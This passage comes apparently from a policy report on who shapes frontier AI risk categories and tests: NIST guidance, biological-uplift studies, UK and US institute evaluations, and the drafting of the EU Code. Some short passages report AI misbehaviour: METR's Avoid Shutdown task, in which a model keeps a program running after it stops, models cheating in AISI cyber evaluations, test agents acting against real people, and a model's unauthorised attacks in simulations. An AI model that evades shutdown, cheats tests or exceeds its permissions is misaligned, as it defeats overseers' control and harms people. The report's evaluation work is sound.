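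A citation shows that the drafters had a source at hand, but doesn't establish that the source decided the category. The Apollo experiment is on the list, but its subject did not become one of the twelve risks. Drafters also cite work they happen to know. Shomik Jain, one of the eight NIST staff and guest researchers named in the acknowledgments, is the lead author of a paper on the list. Drafters may also cite a work without accepting its methods. OpenAI's technical report gave GPT-4's scores on professional exams, but NIST warns in an appendix that success on a profession's licensing exam does not establish that a system is reliable in that profession.

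### The evidence on biological weapons

The profile's short section on CBRN weapons links to four studies: one by a developer, one by a nonprofit and two by university researchers.

Soice and colleagues at MIT had students without scientific training ask chatbots for help causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested several candidate pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show how much the students would have found with a search engine. Sandbrink, at Oxford, distinguished language models from specialised biological design tools. He argued that language models might give more people access to existing dangers, while design tools might make the worst possible attack worse. NIST follows this distinction and discusses the design tools separately.

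OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, did have a comparison group. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants completed tasks covering five stages of an attack, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, and graders scored their answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

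The other controlled study came from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, where Mouton and colleagues gave small teams up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Experts judged how feasible the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the teams with a chatbot and those without.

NIST concluded that language models had given "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". OpenAI had an interest in that result, but RAND, which had no model to sell, reached a similar one. Such independent agreement supports a transfer of expertise. However, the conclusion is stronger than the data justify, because each of OpenAI's comparisons had about 25 people per group. A moderate benefit could easily fail to reach statistical significance in groups that small, and the averages did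 favour GPT-4.

NIST limited its statement to the models available at the time of the studies, and newer models soon made it out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The company added its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

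Laboratory evidence is less alarming. In summer 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of tasks similar to the steps needed to produce a virus. Those with language models completed the whole series no more often than those with only the internet, and very few in either group completed it. Models now add a lot to written plans, and the July 2024 wording is no longer a safe guide to how much. How much they help a beginner in the lab is much less clear.

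### The draft guidance on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) is much closer to a company safety framework than the profile is. The institute, which later became CAISI and then CAISSI, wrote it mainly for the companies that first develop powerful models. The second draft, from January 2025, sets seven objectives for developers: identify how people might misuse the model, plan for that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose what they have done. Developers choose how to meet these objectives, and they judge the remaining risk against their own tolerance. The draft sets no capability thresholds.

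The draft also leaves out loss of control, but for a different reason. It deals with people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, and excludes accidents.

The biggest change from the first draft, along with two long appendices on particular dangers, was a greater emphasis on marginal risk. This is the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. In the appendix on cyber attacks, the institute shows how a developer might calculate it. Let B be the harm that a type of attack causes now, and f the share of an attacker's time that the model can automate. The attacker can then carry out 1/(1 − f) times as many attacks, so the marginal risk is:

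B × [1/(1 − f) − 1]

If an attack takes ten hours and a model does two hours of the work, f is 0.2. In a forty-hour week the attacker can carry out five attacks instead of four, and the marginal risk is a quarter of B. The institute warns that real effects will not be this regular. Additional targets may be harder to break into, or the reduced effort may attract more attackers.

The marginal risk a developer reports depends heavily on what counts as existing without the model. The institute tells developers to take account of tools that attackers already have, including "existing models", whereas Anthropic's first policy and California's SB 53 exclude other companies' models from the comparison. If existing models were included and each new model made successful attacks 10% more common than the one before, every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after seven models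 such attacks would be almost twice as common. Including a model makes sense when anyone can download it, because nobody can take it back, but less sense when its developer can still restrict access.

The standard is useful to developers, but the notes cite a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another agency in the Department of Commerce, and a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, most of them academics, on models that anyone can download. The notes do not trace the standard to a frontier developer. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which announced the second draft, mentions comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, has written that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

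The appendix on chemical and biological weapons draws more clearly on OpenAI's work, though for its metrics rather than for the risk category. It cites OpenAI's biological study and RAND's as examples of research that covers a whole attack, from "ideation" to "release", OpenAI's names for the first and last of its five stages. The institute also recommends that graders consider completeness, time taken and innovation in addition to accuracy, all of which OpenAI had measured. It adds another measure, whether a plan would avoid detection.

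The institute also asks for more than OpenAI and RAND had done. It recommends studies large enough to rule out a worrying effect, and close attention to the best performers, because one unusually successful novice may matter more than a small average gain. It also recommends that laboratory studies give people enough time to fail and try again. These recommendations would make testing more expensive, and they make it harder for a developer to present a small, inconclusive study as reassurance.

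In the appendix, the institute also proposes that developers and the government combine what they know. Developers know what their models can do, while officials have secret information about who might attempt an attack and what is stopping them. This gives the government a reason to work closely with developers that has nothing to do with regulatory capture.

In the cyber appendix, the institute relies more on existing computer security practice. It asks whether a model would let attackers do more in the same time or succeed more often, and whether it would attract people who could not have attacked before. For measurement, it describes "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Students and professionals competed in these exercises for years before anyone tested a language model on them. The institute cautions that the exercises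 are simpler than real targets, and better for comparing two models than for estimating how much damage either could do.

About ten of the draft's 111 endnotes cite something that a large AI developer wrote without outside authors. Many of the rest cite public bodies, universities and nonprofits such as METR. But counting notes is an unreliable way to measure influence here, because a source can shape a recommendation without being cited for it. The institute recommends a "margin of safety" between the risk a developer has measured and the risk it expects in the real world. This resembles the buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which may have influenced the recommendation substantially, but the notes to it do not mention Anthropic. The draft cites Anthropic's policy elsewhere, for the minor point that developers might forecast how far better tools will improve a model.

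The comment period closed in March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Its website still showed the second draft in March 2026.

### What NIST measures now

NIST's guidance since then has dealt more with how to test than with which dangers to test for. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft on running automated benchmarks, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and observed there that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. NIST, a public measurement agency that sells no AI models, therefore agrees with OpenAI and Anthropic that the science of testing is young, though this does not settle what the rules should be.

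Another report, AI 800-3, is about statistics. A benchmark score is usually a percentage of correct answers, which depends on the particular questions in the test. NIST proposes a method that estimates how difficult each question is, and how well a model would do on other questions of the same kind. In a simple version of such a method, the chance p of a correct answer follows from a model's ability a and a question's difficulty d:

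log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. Estimates like these can show that a small lead on a benchmark is probably luck, or that a question is too easy to be informative.

NIST demonstrated the method on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). Researchers at AI companies helped to create all three. Borrowing these benchmarks is fairly harmless, because they serve as examples and the method would work on any others. A regulator could also use the method to find weaknesses in a test that a developer helped to write.

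NIST has also begun to build its own tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that keeps test data hidden before the evaluation so that developers cannot train models on it. It starts with models that interpret images and text. A separate pilot called ARIA combines experts' assessments with feedback from people who try out the systems, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. These programmes make NIST less dependent on developers for measuring general performance and everyday use, but neither is designed mainly to measure the dangers that frontier safety frameworks cover.

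Other governments now cite NIST's work. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers who want to evaluate AI agents to NIST's AI 800-2 and a protocol by METR, among other works. A developer's method could therefore reach a government through NIST, with only NIST named in the reference.

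## Published tests: what government institutes measure and with whose methods

Guidance such as NIST's lets its users choose which tests to run. Government AI institutes have to choose the tests they run, and their reports on particular models name those tests and usually give the scores. These reports are the most direct evidence of who supplies the metrics that governments use.

### What the institutes test for

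The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers most of the dangers in the company frameworks. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and human influence. The autonomy tests in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* include simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, for which Anthropic's current policy has no threshold. AISI has also posted about its work on fraud, chatbots that flatter their users, and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Few of these last subjects appear in any company's framework.

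The US institute, which published its reports as CAISI until it was renamed in September, has different priorities. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Testing mathematics helps show how far one country's models trail another's, though skill at mathematics is not a danger in itself. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists tracking competition with China among the institute's focus areas. An earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, which NIST announced in September 2025, also compared cost and adoption and looked for censorship. The US government appears to have set this agenda, rather than the frontier developers.

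The EU AI Office uses the Code of Practice's list of four risks that signatories must always assess. The table shows the public lists next to the companies' thresholds.

| | AISI | CAISI, reports of May to July 2026 | EU Code | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Only whether models refuse to help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
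| Autonomy or loss of control | Yes | No | Yes | Sabotage and automated research | Self-improvement | Automated research and misalignment |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The British list is closest to the companies' own, but the dates are weak evidence of who followed whom. AISI has evaluated models since November 2023, when only one of the three companies, Anthropic, had published a framework.

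### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published what is still the fullest public account of a pre-release test, on OpenAI's model o1. The two institutes ran separate tests and compared their findings. The hacking score is the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of ten attempts. The other scores are averages for a single attempt.

| Test | Who built it | Size | o1 | Comparison |
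|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US) | University: Stanford | 40 tasks | 45% | 35% for the best other model |
| LAB-Bench (US) | Nonprofit: FutureHouse | 1,166 questions used | Near expert level on one of five sets | PhD-level experts did better on the other four |
| MLAgentBench (US) | University: Stanford | 9 tasks used | 48% | 49% for the best other model; 100% is the best human result |
| Private hacking tasks (UK) | AISI with outside experts | 32 tasks | 79% on the easiest level, 36% on the next (both hacking sets together) | 90% and 46% |
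| CSAW competition (UK) | University: New York University | 15 tasks | Included above | Included above |
| Hypothesis Testing, Local Research, Debug Small Libraries, Calculate Profit, Agent Corrections, Interpret Data, Avoid Shutdown, Make REST API, Debug ML, Copycat LLM API, Data Deduplication (UK) | Nonprofit: METR | 11 task families | 0% to 90% | 0% to 100% |
| GAIA (UK) | Developers: mainly Meta and Hugging Face | 165 questions | 50%, 44% and 26% by level | 44%, 33% and 21% |
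| Bugged Tools (UK) | Developer: OpenAI | 1,000 variants | 24% | 73% |
| Sad Servers (UK) | A training website for engineers | 13 problems | 78% easy, 35% hard | 82% and 36% |

Developers built only two of these 19 task sets. The American institute's method for comparing models with the best human result was also "inspired by" an OpenAI evaluation. Bugged Tools, an OpenAI test, gives a model software that sometimes returns wrong answers and checks whether the model notices. o1 did far worse on it than OpenAI's previous model and Anthropic's, perhaps because the early version that the institutes received had trouble using tools.

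METR was a much bigger supplier. The institutes write that "just over half" of the UK's 14 task families came from METR, but they credit it with 11 in their references. METR also supplied most of the estimates of how long a human expert would need for each task. One of its tests, Avoid Shutdown, is directly relevant to loss of control. The model must leave behind a program that writes a certain value to a file after the model has stopped running, while an adversary tries to prevent this. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 21%.

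METR sells no frontier model, so its authorship is some evidence of independent expertise. But METR, a small nonprofit, had also advised Anthropic on the first safety framework, and a government and a company that both take their idea of dangerous autonomy from METR could share its mistakes.

The institutes adapted tests that others had written. The American staff fixed faulty tasks, dropped four of MLAgentBench's 13, and rewrote 200 multiple-choice biology questions so that models had to produce the answers themselves. Scores generally fell, which suggests that models had earned part of their original scores by eliminating wrong options. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cyber security agency, whose advice few companies could have obtained for themselves, read the records of the hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

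The numbers are less precise than they look. On Cybench, o1's ten-point lead is a difference of only four tasks, and the standard errors are about eight points. The report also gives two different figures for o1 on the UK's second level of hacking tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results.

The institutes' tests did not decide whether OpenAI could release o1. The institutes warned readers not to take their findings as a judgment that the model was safe or fit for release, and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions the tests but omits the results. OpenAI's own risk ratings mattered more. Under the rules in its *o3-mini system card* (2025), the company could release a model only if it rated the risk after safeguards as medium or lower.

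### Tests that the institutes built themselves

By 2026 both institutes had more tests of their own. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from a company in Beijing. CAISI used twelve benchmarks, eight of which it built itself. The last two rows of the table show British tests, and their GLM-5.2 figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

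| Test | Who built it | Size, where published | GLM-5.2 | Best US result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | University: Carnegie Mellon | 41 software flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | CAISI, from Arizona State University's challenges | 285 challenges | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| PortBench | CAISI | | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Developer: OpenAI | 489 problems | 75.3% | 89.6% |
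| FrontierScience | Developer: OpenAI | | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | University: New York University, with some company researchers | | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | CAISI, from a mathematics contest | 30 problems | 98.6% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | CAISI, from a mathematics contest | 55 problems | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| SMT 2025 | CAISI, from a mathematics contest | 58 problems | 97.8% | 98.7% |
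| HijackEval | CAISI | 31 public attacks | No successful attacks | |
| Cyber safeguards | CAISI | 30 requests | Refused most | |
| Biology safeguards | CAISI | | Answered more than US models did | |
| The Last Ones | AISI, with security experts | 32 steps | Step 11 on average | Step 28.5 on average |
| Cooling Tower | AISI, with security experts | | | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |

CAISI also used older results from six tests to estimate the overall trend. Cybench, CVE-Bench, Breakpoint and MMLU Pro come mainly from universities. A nonprofit and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI created MMMLU.

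OpenAI's two benchmarks in the table measure skill at programming and science. To test for dangers such as writing working attacks or answering dangerous questions, CAISI used its own tests and a university's. It built the mathematics tests from existing contest problems, which is easier than writing new ones, so the count of eight somewhat overstates how much it created.

GLM-5.2's programming scores show why private tests are useful. Z.ai placed the model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language so that it behaves like the original.

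Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models depended heavily on the choice of tests. The estimated gap was about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, and about eight months on those CAISI committed to before seeing the results. On hacking alone, AISI found that the leading open models were four to seven months behind. These figures could all be right, because they measure different mixtures of skills, but a government that accepted only DeepSeek's would think Chinese developers were much closer to the frontier than CAISI's estimate suggests.

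CAISI combines the benchmarks into one rating, with the statistical method that NIST describes in its guidance. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260, so the ratio of their odds is:

10^((1260 − 800)/400) ≈ 14

This calculation gives equal weight to cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. A government interested mainly in cyber attacks could reasonably weight them differently and get another rating.

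AISI's best-known tests are its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In The Last Ones, a model starts with a foothold in a network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, finished once in ten attempts. AISI points out that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

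Even with a good test, testers make decisions that change the score. AISI has found that models score higher with more computing power, and that they cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment published two weeks later. A developer that ran the official test itself would make the same decisions about its own model.

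### The EU's study of safety benchmarks

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned a study of whether safety benchmarks could help decide which models have systemic risk. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) found promising tests but large gaps. The opinions are the author's, not the Commission's. The study is based on the third draft of the Code, which already named the four risks, and gives examples of what testers could use for each.

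| Risk in the Code | Examples in the study | Who built them |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | CyberSecEval | Meta |
| CBRN | RAND's work on biological knowledge; Anthropic's safety levels | A nonprofit and a developer |
| Harmful manipulation | MakeMePay | OpenAI |
| | TruthfulQA | Oxford University and OpenAI |
| | ToxiGen | Universities, a nonprofit institute and Microsoft |
| | OpenDeception, ForbiddenQuestions, VLDBench | Universities and research institutes |
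| Loss of control | Time horizon | METR |

Developers are more prominent here than in the institutes' own reports. Anthropic's safety levels are a set of protections for models that reach a certain ability, rather than a benchmark. Vanschoren's list of general tools for running tests includes AISI's Inspect, EleutherAI's LM Eval Harness, and AILuminate from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. AILuminate covers twelve hazards, and many models fail on more than 10% of its prompts.

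The tests for manipulation do not measure the large-scale or high-stakes manipulation that the Code covers. MakeMePay measures whether one AI system can persuade another to hand over money, TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ToxiGen concerns hate speech. AISI has come closer with large experiments on how conversations with AI change people's opinions.

METR's time horizon is a better test. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months when Vanschoren wrote, and at that rate it would grow from one hour to 16 hours in 28 months. But it also captures only part of the risk, because it does not show whether a model would use this ability to escape control.

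Vanschoren thanks two Google DeepMind researchers for discussions, but the recommendations do not simply favour developers. They would let regulators classify a model as a systemic risk because of its harmful behaviour, even if its general ability was below the frontier. Regulators would also help define the benchmarks and update them, possibly every six months. All models would face a cheap first screening, and only those capable enough or meant for sensitive uses would go on to expensive tests.

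The EU also helps set common methods as one of the ten members of NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, alongside the UK and the US. CAISI's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes the network's shared testing practices, which could reduce each regulator's reliance on any one company's methods.

### Who controls access

The institutes write or choose most of their own tests, but they need the developer's cooperation to run them on closed models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for this. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test. It was the second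 time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

The American agreements are also voluntary. They cover versions of models with few or no guardrails, and OpenAI and Anthropic accepted similar terms in 2024, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. CDO Magazine reports that the government has since renegotiated those 2024 agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

A company could punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing an institute's access. There is little public sign that this risk has silenced AISI. Three days after Kelly's article, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It has also published a method for breaking the strongest safeguards. An institute that avoided offending developers would probably not have published either, but outsiders cannot know how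 many other findings AISI may have withheld.

Test results also depend on how much time the testers have. The institutes tested o1 in what they call a "limited period", during which they ran trial versions of their tests, looked for faults, ran the full set, fixed more faults and ran everything again. Anyone who used the model after its release had longer to find a clever technique. The institutes also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so they may have underestimated what o1 could do.

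Testers also need access to a version without safeguards, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have succeeded. CAISI and AISI therefore switched off the outer filters when they tested American models' hacking skills. CAISI did not remove the refusal training from GLM-5.2's American competitors. Someone who stole one of those models might be able to remove that training too, so the test could miss some of the capabilities the thief would gain.

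The institutes need much less help from developers to test open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without using Z.ai's service. American testers therefore have more freedom with Chinese open models than with the American models that are usually more capable.

CAISI's publications have a similar slant. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published at least five assessments of Chinese models, including one on Kimi K2 Thinking that NIST released. American models appear in them mainly for comparison. The counts of who built which test therefore describe the work the institutes chose to publish, and may not hold for all of it. In the o1 report, AISI withheld its biology results without explaining why, although details of how a model helps with pathogens could be useful to an attacker. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*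 (2026) reported in September that the government had completed its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. The unpublished tests could rely on developers' methods much more or much less than the published ones do.

An institute can also lack the means to run a test safely. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute gives its agents open internet access and disables some safety filters. In July, AISI found that some of these agents had acted against real people and organisations. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and added tighter internet controls and live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that most testing could resume. During the pause, anyone who wanted measurements from those tests would have had to rely more on the developers.

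### Staff who came from developers

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter praised the UK for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI wrote in early 2024 that it had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford University. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count hiring such people among AISI's successes, especially as AISI pays less than the private sector.

One reading is that this is a simple case of expertise transfer. Someone who has tested unreleased models at a company knows how a test can go wrong and when a developer's explanation is weak. Once that person works for the state, the government can build tests such as the cyber ranges itself instead of asking the company for them. Accepting a pay cut to do this is also some evidence that a person cares about the public side of the work.

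The other reading is cognitive capture, in which former employees share the companies' view of the dangers and are slow to notice any the companies overlooked. Some may also hope to return to a company, which gives them a reason not to antagonize it.

AISI's record fits the first reading better. It has published results that embarrass frontier developers, and its work on fraud and human influence goes beyond most company frameworks. But the second reading mainly predicts omissions, which are harder to see. The best check would be to ask specialists with no connection to the companies what the institute should test, then compare their list with the institute's.

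The institutes also share tools and findings with others. AISI released Inspect, its free software for running tests, in 2024. CAISI has rebuilt several benchmarks in it, including ExploitBench, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety nonprofits around the world use AISI's tools. AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards, and has tested the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own models. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported AISI's figures on the shrinking gap between open and closed models.

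In October 2026 AISI set out the technical practices that it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. The EU Code defines best practice by what providers accept, so if developers adopt this advice, a British institute could influence the standard for companies in the EU.

### Bodies that developers would fund or choose

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, proposed a Standards Body to test frontier models before release. techtrenches.dev's *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* quotes the main terms. Developers would at first share models for up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become compulsory for the American market. Industry would probably provide most of the money. The body would develop its tests "in consultation with Frontier Labs" and only "eventually" build private tests without them. It would also set the threshold for frontier models,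 under a board of independent experts and open-source AI representatives.

The newsletter objects that the companies would fund the body that tests them and help write the tests. Hassabis's model is FINRA, which regulates the American brokerages that fund it. In 2024 it received $958.8 million in regulatory fees from its members. The newsletter cites a study by the law professor Andrew Tuch, who found 18 sanctioned investment bankers in FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013. FINRA had not punished any of them for advising on a public merger or a registered offering. This shows that an industry-funded regulator can overlook an area of its members' work for years, though it does not prove that the funding caused the leniency.

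According to the newsletter, a public body could use public money to hire people who know how to test frontier models. This responds to the usual argument for consulting developers, which is that most of these people work for them. AISI has partly done this, and CAISI has built private tests for hacking, programming and the hijacking of AI agents, so a new body could begin with independent tests in at least these fields. The argument for consulting developers is stronger for biological weapons, where useful tests are harder to make and governments publish less.

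Hassabis's plan does address the institutes' greatest weakness, access. A rule that made testing a condition of sale would give a public tester guaranteed access, which AISI lacks. A government could adopt that rule and fund the tester from taxes or a compulsory levy that companies could not reduce after a bad result.

Other proposals would let developers choose among several private verifiers, as Clark, Hadfield and Ball have suggested in different forms. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. Connecticut has gone furthest. Its pilot allows up to five verifiers, and their certificates would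 help a company in court but not fully protect it.

Supporters expect competition to keep the verifiers' methods up to date, but the verifiers would also compete for customers. Suppose one licensed verifier tests a model for six weeks and fails a third of its clients, while another takes two weeks and passes nearly everyone. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to hire the second. Hassabis's single body would avoid this problem because developers could not go elsewhere. Licensing might also prevent it if officials regularly repeated the verifiers' tests and withdrew licences from the lenient ones, but the officials would then need much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to save them from acquiring.

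The AI Frontiers essay recommends compulsory liability insurance as an alternative. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to test strictly. This should work best for harms that happen often enough for insurers to learn from their losses. Insurers have no record of losses from engineered pandemics, and the damage from one could exceed anything they could pay, so their own losses would be a poor guide to how strictly they should test.

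## Drafting records and interviews: who shaped the wording

Readers can see which categories a regulator adopted from the finished rule, but they need drafts, lobbying papers and participants' accounts to find out who asked for changes and whom the regulator turned down. The EU Code is fairly well documented because its drafters published three versions before the final one and some companies' objections have since become public. US agencies usually publish the comments they receive, so researchers can count what different groups submit.

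### Thirteen chairs and about a thousand participants

The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the Code in September 2024, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). They split into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the group on governance. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs and vice-chairs described themselves as independent and wrote that the AI Act had been their main guide. By then they had received nearly 430 submissions.

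The chairs already knew the developers' ideas well. Bengio and one of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, helped write the 2023 paper on extreme risks by Shevlane and colleagues, most of whom worked for frontier developers. Their part in writing both the paper and the Code could explain much of the resemblance without any lobbying. Neither of them worked for a developer, so this could simply be expertise transfer in a small field. It could also be cognitive capture, if years of working with company researchers had shaped what they considered dangerous. Searching lobbying papers would not reveal either kind of influence.

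The drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Commission released the final text on 10 July 2025, after missing its original May date, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes. Euronews (2025) reported about 1,000 participants in April, while the Commission later gave a total of over 1,400.

### Access to the drafters

*Coded for Privileged Access* gives the fullest account of who could talk to the chairs. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published this investigation with its German counterpart, LobbyControl, in April 2025. The two groups found that the Commission had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, but that the chairs also held separate workshops for companies that develop models. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half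 of the reported invitation list.

The other 350 or so organisations could not attend these workshops, and the investigators' sources said nobody sent them the minutes, despite a commitment to do so. In the general meetings, participants could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions beforehand and vote on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions, but sources said it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, recalled hearing there that only minor changes would be possible.

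Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers did make up fewer than one in ten of the organisations, but thirty companies in a workshop with the chairs have a much better chance of explaining a technical objection than hundreds of organisations on a muted video call. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

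Drafters also have a good reason to meet developers separately. To learn whether a test is feasible, they have to ask the people who run such tests, and companies may not discuss unreleased models in front of competitors and campaigners. The AI Office could still have published minutes with the confidential parts removed. Without minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were explaining how their tests work or asking for weaker duties.

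Corporate Europe Observatory is open about its aim of exposing corporate influence on EU policy, and it blames "Big Tech" for weakening the Code. It based the investigation on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous. The people it quotes by name come mostly from civil society, think tanks and authors' organisations, while the companies' views come from their papers and a meeting with the Commission. The Commission had not replied to the investigators before publication. Their description of the meetings is detailed enough for other participants to dispute. It is good evidence that access was unequal, but weaker evidence that access changed the text.

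According to Kroet, the Commission later denied that technology companies had more access than others, but Kroet does not report its reasons. The separate workshops make the denial hard to accept, unless the Commission meant that everyone could comment in writing. The complaint continued in June 2025, when Nemitz and Oueslati, in the opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting was ending.

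### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The Commission hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

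Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants mostly organised meetings, handled communications and collected questions. But they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A consultant who wanted to please a client could have left an awkward point out of a summary, though the investigators found no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that business ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

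In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission's own tender terms ruled out such conflicts. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported their claim that the Commission had failed to respond to these concerns. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes a separate inquiry, unrelated to the consultants, that followed a complaint by a member of the European Parliament about discrepancies between the Code and the Act.

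### Which risks stayed on the mandatory list

The first draft listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Four of these became the final Code's mandatory risks. The final Code includes automated research under loss of control, so only discrimination was dropped from the mandatory risks.

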